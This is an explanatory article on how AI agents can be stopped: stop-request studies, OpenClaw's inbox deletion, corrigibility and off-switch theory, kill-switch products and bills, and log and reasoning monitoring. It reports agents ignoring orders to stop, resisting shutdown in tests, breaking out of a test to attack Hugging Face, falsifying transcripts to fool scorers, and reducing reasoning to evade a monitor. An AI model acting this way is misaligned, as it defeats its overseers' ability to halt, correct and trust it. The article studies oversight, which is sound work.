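The last two columns show a tradeoff between obeying real requests to stop and ignoring fake ones. Gemini stopped for almost anyone, including an attacker who had hidden a request in a code file, while Fable 5 ignored nearly all the hidden requests but also many of the real ones. A model that receives only text has no reliable way to tell real requests from fake ones, so some failures to stop may be reasonable caution. When Fable 5 had a signature to check, it no longer failed to stop on these tasks.

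In the programmers' sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the signature and the harness had confirmed it. Many of the reasons the models gave concerned the task. Kimi responded to the budget warning, which was an order to stop, as if it were a deadline: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench Verified, failures were also more common late in a task, when some replies claimed that the work was nearly finished. Other failures look like mix-ups. In the programmers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing in 18.5% of the failures for which the researchers recorded a reason.

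In these replays, the researchers blocked any further commands and judged the reply to a single request, so they couldn't tell whether a model that continued would have stopped one step later. The replays also don't cover an agent that prevents its operator from sending a request, and Biyani and colleagues point out that such an agent would get a perfect score.

### The e-mails that Yue could not save from her phone

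Summer Yue, the Meta director whose OpenClaw agent lost her instruction to wait for approval, had the same problem outside the laboratory. In February 2026 she watched from her phone as the agent deleted e-mails from her inbox. The screenshot Willison describes shows that she asked at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

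Yue wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini, the computer that hosted the harness. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host". The agent apologised and promised that it would not happen again, but the promise was just another line in the transcript, which the harness might compact too.

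Yue gave compaction as the cause, which would explain why the agent started deleting without approval, but not why three orders to stop had no effect. OpenClaw users could already send "/stop" in the chat to make the harness end the current run, clear queued messages and stop any sub-agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, readers told her that a plain "stop" would also have worked.

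The code supports them. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the harness from around that time, shows that until then the harness ended a run only when the whole message was "/stop", "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". None of Yue's messages matched, so it treated even "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary conversation.

The change added "stop openclaw", "stop don't do anything" and other phrases to the list, and made the harness ignore trailing exclamation marks. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw (2026) also include "do not do that" and stop words in other languages. All three of Yue's orders are now stop commands. Neither document mentions her, but the match is hard to explain unless her orders prompted the additions.

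Her screenshot doesn't show what the model received, so it is unclear whether the model ignored her orders or the harness delivered them too late. Both are possible in current versions. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the harness by default passes an ordinary message to the model during a run, but only after all running tools have finished. In two other modes, it holds the message until the run ends. The documentation warns that a request to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that the run has stopped, whereas a stop command takes a separate route and reports the actual outcome.

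A longer list of phrases helps, but users in a panic will still use wordings that aren't on it. A visible Stop button doesn't depend on wording.

### Corrigibility and safe interruptibility

Researchers were asking whether an AI system would accept being switched off well before anyone had built a language-model agent. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues used the word "corrigible" for a system that cooperates with correction. As Thorstad summarises their conditions, such a system

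- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off,
- does not manipulate or deceive them,
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, and
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

The usual reason to doubt that a capable system would stop when asked is the argument from instrumental convergence. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

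The philosopher Elliott Thornley made part of this precise in 2024. He considers an agent that can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, press the button itself, or do neither. Under six assumptions about its preferences, the agent prevents the pressing whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed, and presses the button whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if the button is pressed. Rewarding shutdown is therefore hard to get right, because the agent resists if the reward is too small and tries to get itself shut down if the reward is too large.

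Thorstad doubts that such results show that people could not shut down a dangerous system. A system may have several goals, including respect for what people want. A request to stop also gives it new evidence, because someone who urgently wants it to stop has probably noticed something wrong. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog can want to eat something without still wanting to eat it after being told to drop it.

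In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a different problem, in systems that keep learning from rewards while they work. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point for each box it delivers, and its operator stops it whenever it takes a shortcut through a busy doorway. The robot earns fewer points when it is stopped, so it may learn to take the shortcut when the operator isn't looking, or to block its stop button. Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it eventually learns, so that it comes to act as though it would not be interrupted again.

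They proved that some learning methods already have this property. One is Q-learning, which estimates an action's value from the best action that could follow it, whether or not the robot gets to take that next action. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually follows, so interruptions affect its estimates, but a small change fixes this.

### The off-switch game

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a situation in which a system has its own reason to leave its off switch working. The system's goal is to do what is good for a person, but it is uncertain whether its plan is good for her. It can carry out the plan, drop it, or propose it and let her switch the system off.

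Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which is the case.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carry out the plan | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Drop the plan | 0 |
| Let her decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Letting her decide is best because she vetoes the plan only when it would do harm. In general, if u is the plan's value to her, then carrying out the plan is worth E[u], dropping it is worth 0, and letting her decide is worth E[max(u, 0)], where E is the expected value. The third value is never smaller than the other two.

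The advantage depends on the system's uncertainty. If it were certain that the plan was worth +10, acting and asking would both be worth 10, and it would have no reason to preserve the switch. It also depends on her judgement. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, letting her decide is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e.

This stays above zero as long as she is wrong less than about 43% of the time. A more confident system has less reason to tolerate her mistakes. If it thinks the plan is good with probability 0.9, acting at once is worth 7. Letting her decide is worth 9 if she never errs but only 6.8 if she errs one time in five, so by its own calculation the system should then act without asking. The argument also depends on the system wanting what is good for her. A system with some other aim might not value her decision at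 all.

### How far this applies to language models

Whether a language model stops when asked depends on what it learned from training on text and on rewards, and on what its input contains. Nobody builds the model to perform the calculation in the off-switch game, so the game is better read as a description of how a system ought to reason than as a prediction of what a model will do.

Some of Biyani and colleagues' results fit the idea that a request works partly by changing what the system has reason to believe. The models were most likely to stop when the request said the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes, so finishing had no value left. On SWE-bench Verified, they were least likely to stop after the budget warning, which gave them no reason to think the work had lost its value. But each kind of request had only one wording, so other differences between the texts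 could explain these results.

Safe interruptibility matters mainly during training, because the model in a running agent learns nothing lasting from an interruption. But if a company rewards a model for completing tasks and gives no reward for stopping on request, training could favour models that continue when asked to stop. The obvious precaution would be to include stop requests in training and reward the model for obeying them.

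In tests, some models have interfered with a shutdown that would have left their task unfinished. Researchers disagree about how much this shows. In the experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad examines most closely, the behaviour largely disappeared in GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 once the instructions told them to allow shutdown. In Grok 4, it fell to 2% only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated it in three models by explaining how to comply. Munirathinam, however, cites a rate of up to 97% from the same line of work despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, so the effect of an instruction seems to vary widely with the set-up.

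None of these tests involved serious harm, and Thorstad argues that they are weak evidence about a system on the verge of causing a catastrophe. They are stronger evidence for the narrower point that an operator shouldn't rely on the model agreeing to stop.

### When a request is still useful

Ending an agent's loop at once can leave work such as a database conversion half done, and sometimes only the agent has the information needed to finish it safely. In that case, a message such as "finish the current record, release the lock and stop" may do less damage. Under Munirathinam's proposed standard, an agent that receives a stop notice should complete only the minimal step needed to leave things in a safe state, then report what it did and why it stopped.

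*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, describes in more detail how an agent should pause. The agent should hold or cancel its queued operations, save a checkpoint, write a summary of the interruption and ask for confirmation before resuming. The framework counts a run as unsafe if the agent acknowledges the pause but continues with the task.

An operator can combine a request with an enforced stop, so that the agent gets a chance to tidy up but can't use it to continue:

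```
when the operator presses Stop:
    block all tools except those needed for tidying up
    tell the model to leave the work in a safe state
    allow at most 3 more calls or 60 seconds
    end the loop
```

These limits are only examples, and the operator has to choose the permitted tools before anything goes wrong. If the agent is already doing damage, as Yue's was, the operator should end the loop without first asking the model to stop. Each further call could lead to another harmful action, and a tool for tidying an inbox can usually delete everything in it.

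The operator can get a report after ending the loop. She can send the saved transcript to the model in a single call with no tools and ask what it had done and what remained unfinished. The model can't act while writing the answer, but the answer may contain mistakes, so she would still need to compare it with the files.

Requests are also useful to people who don't run the harness. A server's owner can't end the loop of another company's agent. She can cut off its access, for example by revoking its credentials, but a notice also tells the agent why it should leave, and a well-behaved agent can pass the reason on to its operator. Munirathinam's notices carry an identification number, so the server's log can record which agent received a request and when. If the agent continues anyway, that record can help the owner show that the agent was clearly told to stop.

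When a user wants to change a request rather than end the task, sending a message is the natural choice, but agents handle these messages unevenly. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew part of a request midway. The new message generally improved the results, but the agents often kept working from outdated assumptions or gave answers that didn't fit the revised request. When the change is large, it may be safer to end the run, correct the request and start again from the files in their current state.

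## Who can cut the calls: user, operator, provider and government

Several parties besides the user can end a run, regardless of what the model outputs. An administrator can kill the harness, a security team can block its network traffic, and the provider can refuse its calls, perhaps because a government has ordered it to. Controls further from the agent depend less on the harness working properly, but they tend to cut off people uninvolved in the problem.

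### Six controls, from one session to a whole model

Suppose a shop runs three agents on a rented server. One answers customers, one orders stock and one writes product descriptions. All three call one company's model from the same account. If the customer-service agent starts issuing refunds it shouldn't, the shop and the model company between them have six ways to stop it.

| Control | Who can use it | What stops | What can continue | Who else loses service |
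|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the session | the operator, and the user if the harness lets her | one run | other runs, and programs the agent has started | nobody |
| End the process or container | whoever administers the machine | the harness, and everything else in the container | work on other machines | other jobs in the same container |
| Revoke the API key | the operator or the provider | new calls with that key | tools already running, and calls with another key | every program that shares the key |
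| Block traffic at a gateway | the operator's network team | calls that pass through the gateway | calls that take another route | everyone whose traffic fits the rule |
| Suspend the account | the provider | new calls from that account | tools already running, and calls to other providers | the customer's other agents |
| Stop the model for everyone | the provider | all calls to the model on its servers | calls to other models, or to copies on other companies' servers | every customer who uses the model |

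Interrupting the session relies on the harness's own code. If the harness has frozen, an administrator can instead end its process through the operating system. On a server, the harness often runs in a container, a closed-off package containing a program and the files it needs. Stopping the container also stops any other program the agent has started inside it. But many hosting systems automatically replace a container that stops, so the administrator has to turn off automatic replacement too.

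An API key is a secret string that identifies the customer to the provider. Codex sends its credentials in a request header, as Bolin describes. Once somebody revokes the key, the server refuses the next request, and the harness receives an error instead of a reply. The harness keeps running and may retry for hours. If the operator later gives it a new key, it can continue the task from the saved transcript.

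Revoking a key doesn't necessarily end a reply that the server has already started. It may not close an existing connection either, which matters for harnesses that keep one connection open throughout a run. A cancel request needs valid credentials, so an operator who revokes her only key can no longer use it to cancel a background job. It is safer to cancel the job, check its status and then revoke the key.

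If the shop's three agents share a key, revoking it stops the stock orders along with the refunds. Two security specialists interviewed in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* recommend ways to avoid this. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert advises companies to list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent's workload its own identity, which an administrator can revoke through the cloud service's existing controls. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular would keep that identity separate from that of the person who launched the agent and limit it to the permissions the task needs.

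Sherlock also recommends credentials that expire, so that an agent loses access unless somebody or something renews them. If a credential lasts L minutes and the operator stops renewing it at a random moment, the agent keeps access for another L/2 minutes on average and L at most. For a one-hour credential, the average is 30 minutes. This is far too slow for an emergency, but it will eventually stop an agent that everyone has forgotten about, as long as renewal is not automatic.

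A gateway is a server through which an organisation routes its agents' calls. A single rule on the gateway can block any number of agents, whatever keys they use, and can block their tools as well as their calls to the model. It cannot block an agent that bypasses the gateway, such as one on a programmer's laptop that reaches the provider through her phone's connection.

The provider's controls are less precise because the provider receives requests without necessarily knowing which agent sent them. Unless the shop had given each agent its own key, the provider would struggle to cut off the refund agent and leave the other two running.

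In June 2026, a government restriction on some customers led a provider to suspend two models for everyone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

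### Where the loop runs

Which of these controls is nearest to hand depends on whose machine runs the harness and whose machine runs the model.

| Where the loop runs | How to end it directly | Can a provider refuse the calls? |
|---|---|---|
| On the user's machine | end the process | yes, but the user may be able to switch providers |
| On the operator's servers | end the process or container | yes, but the operator may be able to switch providers |
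| On the provider's servers | send the provider's cancel or interrupt command | yes, and the provider can also end the loop |
| On private hardware with an open-weight model | end the harness or the program that runs the model | no |

A programmer who runs Codex on her laptop can end the process whenever she likes. She can also change the address to which Codex sends its calls, so if OpenAI suspended her account mid-task, she could switch to another company's model, or to an open-weight model on the same laptop, and continue with the readable part of the transcript. A harness with a list of fallback providers might switch automatically, because a suspension looks much like a server failure to it.

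Account suspension therefore reliably stops an agent only when the operator also wants it to stop or has no other model to switch to. It can delay an operator who is determined to keep the agent running, and perhaps leave her with a less capable model. But the provider is a useful backup for an operator who has lost control of her own agent, because it can refuse the agent's calls even if she has lost access to the machine running the harness.

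When the loop runs on the operator's servers, the user usually has only the controls that the operator has built into the interface. A customer of the shop can't kill the agent's process or revoke its API key. If the agent has her address wrong and keeps sending parcels to a neighbour, she has to reach somebody at the shop who can stop it.

With background requests and hosted agents, the customer depends on the provider to carry out a cancel command. The provider can also end the loop directly, which it can't do when the harness runs elsewhere. It could stop a hosted agent while the customer is asleep, if its staff or monitoring software noticed a reason to.

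An open-weight model running on hardware the operator owns or rents has no provider, and the company that published the model can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Ending either the harness or the program that runs the model stops the loop. If the hardware belongs to a cloud company, that company can switch it off, though it may not know what its customer is running. If the hardware is in the operator's own building, an outsider has to persuade the operator, get a court or the police to act, or cut the electricity.

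### The British advice on pulling the plug

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had done things nobody had authorised. As Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency wants organisations to "always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt an agent immediately. It warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough, so organisations should also be able to quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the servers that run the model.

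Each cut can stop activity that another would leave running. Cutting off access to the model prevents the agent from making new tool calls, but a script it started ten minutes ago may still be uploading files. Disconnecting the network stops the upload, but an agent with a model on the same machine could keep changing local files until somebody ends the process.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommends running the agent separately from its supporting systems and from the model's servers, where possible. An administrator can then cut the agent's link to the model without shutting down the machine that holds the logs.

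Stopping an agent also requires someone to be available to do it. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends naming the people responsible for an agent and monitoring it in real time. It suggests running first experiments during office hours and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. It also encourages organisations to make their agents easy to identify, for example through network addresses that outsiders can look up. An outsider who notices an agent attacking their server could then contact someone able to stop it.

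The agency describes four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no outside access. At the strictest level, the agent has the fewest ways to cause trouble outside, but the model runs locally, so no provider can stop the agent. This is acceptable only if the organisation can reliably stop it on site.

All this is advice, and interim advice at that. The NCSC is working on formal guidance that will replace it.

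### Kill switches on sale

Security companies have begun to sell this ability. In November 2026 the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike (2026) introduced an "AI Kill Switch" at its European conference. The switch is part of Falcon Guardian, which finds and monitors the agents inside an organisation. An authorised administrator triggers it, and the software logs the action.

According to CrowdStrike's press release, the switch stops a running agent, keeps it from restarting on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cuts off its access to the company's network. The release describes ending an agent "where it runs" and says the product is available today. But its list of functions says the software stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint" (a laptop, server or other device). So at launch, the switch appears to have worked only at the gateway, with the ability to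 end the agent's process on the device still to come.

These are the vendor's claims, and the release contains a customer's endorsement but no test results. SiliconANGLE reports that before the launch, a CrowdStrike speaker named Shipley was asked about a kill switch for rogue agents and replied that the company didn't have one, at least not in the form customers might expect.

TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists several similar controls sold by other companies, including one from Straiker that can suspend an agent or revoke its access to particular tools and data. JetStream Security offers a way to disable one agent without disturbing the others. Trust3 AI's product can act automatically when an agent's "security score" falls below a set level. An automatic trigger doesn't have to wait minutes for a person to decide, but a badly chosen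 score could cause it to shut down an agent that was doing its job.

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, doubts that stopping an agent is the hard part. "A brake doesn't tell you when to press it," he told Cybernews in *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. A security team must first notice the harm and identify the agent responsible. An organisation with hundreds of agents sharing credentials might have a working off switch and still not know which agent to use it on.

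### The AI Kill Switch Act

A company can buy a switch to stop its own agents, but nothing requires a model company to keep one for its models. To change that, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

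The bill is aimed at a small number of companies. It applies to AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. To be covered, a company must also operate the system, offer it to others through an API or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

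The revenue test may leave a gap. If each new model counts as a separate technology, a model released in March would have earned nothing in the previous year, so the law would not cover it until the following January at the earliest. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close the gap when updating the definitions, which the law would require within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

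Also within 90 days, the Secretary would have to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the technical ability to

- stop inference of the model,
- end users' access to it,
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses certain risks, and
- shut the system down.

These are the provider's controls from the bottom of the first table, plus a control on patterns of use. A pattern might be thousands of accounts sending the same kind of request. A rule against it could stop an agent that moves from one API key to another. The bill doesn't require a stop button in the harness, so it would not have helped Summer Yue with her e-mails.

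The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the ability to throttle, or slow down, a system as one of the requirements. The draft text of 13 July is weaker, since the Secretary would only have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing inference, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

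The Secretary could also order a company to use its switch. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and find that a "covered incident" had occurred, and the action ordered would have to be proportionate. The company would have to carry it out "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's parameters and operating records, and notify operators and users where it could. It would then confirm that it had complied, and officials would check.

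A company could petition the Secretary for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Penalties would run to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Thirty days of defiance could cost $600 million, more than the yearly revenue that brings a company under the law.

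### What counts as an incident

Four kinds of event would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one,
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage,
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

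The last of these includes a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission, subverts its monitoring or gains unauthorised access to its own parameters. The definition sets no minimum amount of damage, so an order could come before anybody was hurt, which is sensible for an emergency power. But companies must also report each incident that meets the definition within 15 days of learning about it. Read literally, the definition might include a coding agent that switched off a failing test against instructions, and companies could have to report thousands of such incidents.

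The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but that attack began in an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover a similar case, and Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event apparently would not trigger the emergency power.

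The text defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has broken out onto the internet is arguably no longer in one. But "other structured testing" is undefined, and an unreleased model isn't available to third parties or earning revenue. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the system behind the attack "was directed to do something, and then did it" (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). If a court agreed, it might also find no unintended goal. A clause covering any test that affects outside systems would resolve most of this ambiguity.

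### Other bills and laws

Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee as of 26 November 2026. House Democrats had elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, and he wanted the bill passed before the current Congress ended in early January.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide whether to use it. Kennedy asked for unanimous consent on 16 September to speed the bill up, but Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and that Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

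A third bill, the Frontier Act, deals mainly with audits. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power could apply to a model still in training, which the AI Kill Switch Act generally could not cover because of its revenue test.

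California has so far only ordered a study. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. One idea on their list is a kill switch for the most advanced models. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required certain developers to be able to shut their models down completely (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). The new proposal would go further than that bill by having an independent organisation continually check that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

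Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. That person usually works for the organisation that uses the system, so the control is close to the agent's loop and a stop affects one application. The "safe state" requirement addresses work that is dangerous to leave half done.

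| Measure | Who could order a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security | in a House committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | the company | blocked from a fast track in the Senate on 16 September 2026 |
| Frontier Act | the Commerce Secretary, for a company's AI development | introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| California's executive order | open | recommendations due by 16 November 2026 |
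| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | the person overseeing the system | adopted, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet |

### Objections and replies

Shutting down a model also stops the services that depend on it. IT Brew warns that some of these may be critical, and Paul asked in the Senate whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Few makers of medical software would meet the thresholds in the House bill, so most would not have to build one. But a shutdown would still disable their software if it calls a covered model.

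Supporters of the bill can point to its graduated measures. The Secretary would have to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and could require companies to be able to move services to an earlier model. Moving to an earlier model would work well only if that model did not have the same fault. Even then, prescription software that its maker had tested with one model might give worse answers with another. Hospitals and other operators would still need a way to work without the model, as they do for any other outage.

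An IT Brew article raises the question of who stops an agent built into a company's accounting software, the software's vendor or the customer's head of IT. In practice both usually can, each at a different point. Disputes are more likely over restarting, because the customer can stop its own use without asking anybody but can't turn the service back on if the vendor has cut it.

Government involvement worries Thierer more. He told Reason that officials were "very unlikely" to solve a cyber intrusion immediately with such a law, and far more likely to use it in the wrong way. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would get no access to companies' servers and no shutdown button of its own. This limits abuse, but it also makes the power slower to use. An order would require a finding and consultation with two other officials, and the company would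 then have to carry it out, while an agent may need only seconds to do damage.

Thierer is therefore probably right that a government order would rarely stop an attack in progress. An order would be more useful over days, against a company that knew its model was causing harm and refused to act. A company required to maintain a switch, however, could use it at once without waiting for an order. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, argues in the release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. The export controls in June also suggest that, without a law written for the purpose, the government will use a clumsier one.

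Thierer also expects companies to do what the law requires and then stop competing on safety, which would create "a sort of false baseline". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network replies in effect that good controls pay for themselves, because developers who can shut down their agents will win customers. If so, companies would build the switches without a law. The case for the law rests on companies that wouldn't build a switch, or would build one and never test it. California's idea of independent checks is meant to address untested switches, while the House bill provides for an audit only after an order.

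An agent that can break out of a test environment might also disable its own kill switch. An ordinary customer's agent has little chance of disabling a switch on the provider's servers, since it can only send them requests. The danger is greater when the provider uses its own agents inside the systems that run its models, and it would then have to keep the switch and its credentials where none of those agents can reach them. The House bill treats interference with a shutdown as an incident, but the switch may already have failed by the time such an incident occurs.

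Open-weight models are the hardest case for any law of this kind. The House bill covers companies that operate a model and offer it to others, so it could reach a large hosting service but not a person who runs a downloaded copy at home. When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how a company releases its model's parameters, but a wider definition wouldn't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible" to implement and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He advises companies to control their own agents and use ordinary attack detection to keep other people's agents out of their systems.

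## What the operator can see, and how soon

All these controls depend on somebody noticing that an agent has gone wrong. The loop makes this easier because everything the model receives and every action it requests passes through software that can keep a copy. But even a complete record can't help anyone stop the agent if nobody looks at it until the agent has finished.

### What the harness can record

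A harness can save every instruction, tool call and result, with the time of each, with almost no overhead. For the programmer with the failing test, the log would contain each command the agent requested, the error messages that came back and the line it changed. She wouldn't have to rely on the agent's closing message, which may describe work the agent didn't do.

Records of this kind let outsiders reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. OpenAI later gave more than a thousand transcripts to Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000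 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had never authorised, and how about 700 of them later joined the attack.

No one could have followed all this as it happened. In the earlier cost example, the transcript reached 104,000 tokens after 100 steps, or about 78,000 English words. The agent might produce that in half an hour, but a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than five hours to read it. Companies therefore have other models do most of the reading, and people look at what those models flag.

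### What the log leaves out

The most obvious gap in what the operator can see is the model's reasoning, most of which OpenAI returns to Codex encrypted. In Bolin's README example, the readable part is a short summary headed "Adding an architecture diagram for README.md", which Codex can display as it arrives.

The operator's log covers the whole task but contains only a summary of the model's reasoning. The provider can read the full reasoning but may not be able to tell which requests came from the same agent. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can log both the whole task and the full reasoning.

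Tools that run on the provider's servers leave a second gap in what the operator can see. When Codex uses OpenAI's web search, the harness receives only what OpenAI's server reports about the search and can't check it. If the provider hosts the whole agent, the customer's log contains only what the provider reports.

The log also records little about programs the agent has started. It contains the command that launched a script and whatever the script printed while the harness was waiting. If the script then spends an hour uploading files, the uploads don't appear in the log. To see them, the operator has to monitor the machine and the network as well. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), one of the earliest alerts about its agents came from a security tool that detected one computer probing others on the internal network.

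Even a good transcript covers only one agent. Each of the 1,200 transcripts contained the messages its agent had read or written, and a reader would have needed to see many transcripts to recognise an organised effort. OpenAI admits that in early July the people leading its incident response did not know the message board existed or understand what it meant.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases they saw were small. At least 20% of the agents in their data expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The agents always said they aimed to fool the scoring program, which they wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers. A person reading the same transcript would have been fooled too. To rely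 on a log, an operator has to keep it where the agent's tools cannot write and compare it with a record from a separate source, such as the network.

Oddly, these agents did little to disguise their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Many described their cheating openly.

### How far GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be monitored

Model companies have found an agent's written reasoning useful because monitors can search it for signs of trouble, but it may become less useful. On 3 September 2026, the day it began releasing its most capable model, OpenAI reported that this model's reasoning gives monitors less information than its predecessors' reasoning did.

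OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three kinds of monitor. In each test, Astra does a task, and the monitor, which is an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did. Suppose the monitor recognises the behaviour in question in a share t of the cases where it occurred, and correctly reports its absence in a share n of the others. Its score is

g² = t × n.

With t = 0.8 and n = 0.9, the score is 0.72. A monitor that flags everything has n = 0 and scores nothing.

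| What the monitor reads besides the input | Result for Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| The written reasoning only | lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Tool calls, their results and final answers only | higher |
| Reasoning, tool calls and results | generally lower |

Most of the drop comes from Astra writing less. It often leaves out the evidence the monitor would need, and sometimes it writes no reasoning at all. When Astra writes as much as Sol, the gap mostly closes, but on one task about destructive actions, its reasoning was still less informative at equal length.

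The better result for actions is partly misleading. In one test, both models smuggled confidential figures out in a document, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them clumsily. OpenAI notes that Astra was no less inclined to hide them.

OpenAI also tested how well Astra can avoid a monitor when it tries, by giving models instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A model that can control its reasoning in this way could also make it look innocent to a monitor.

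In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor existed, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote far less reasoning, and in some attacks none. The monitor then caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that also read Astra's actions still caught them all.

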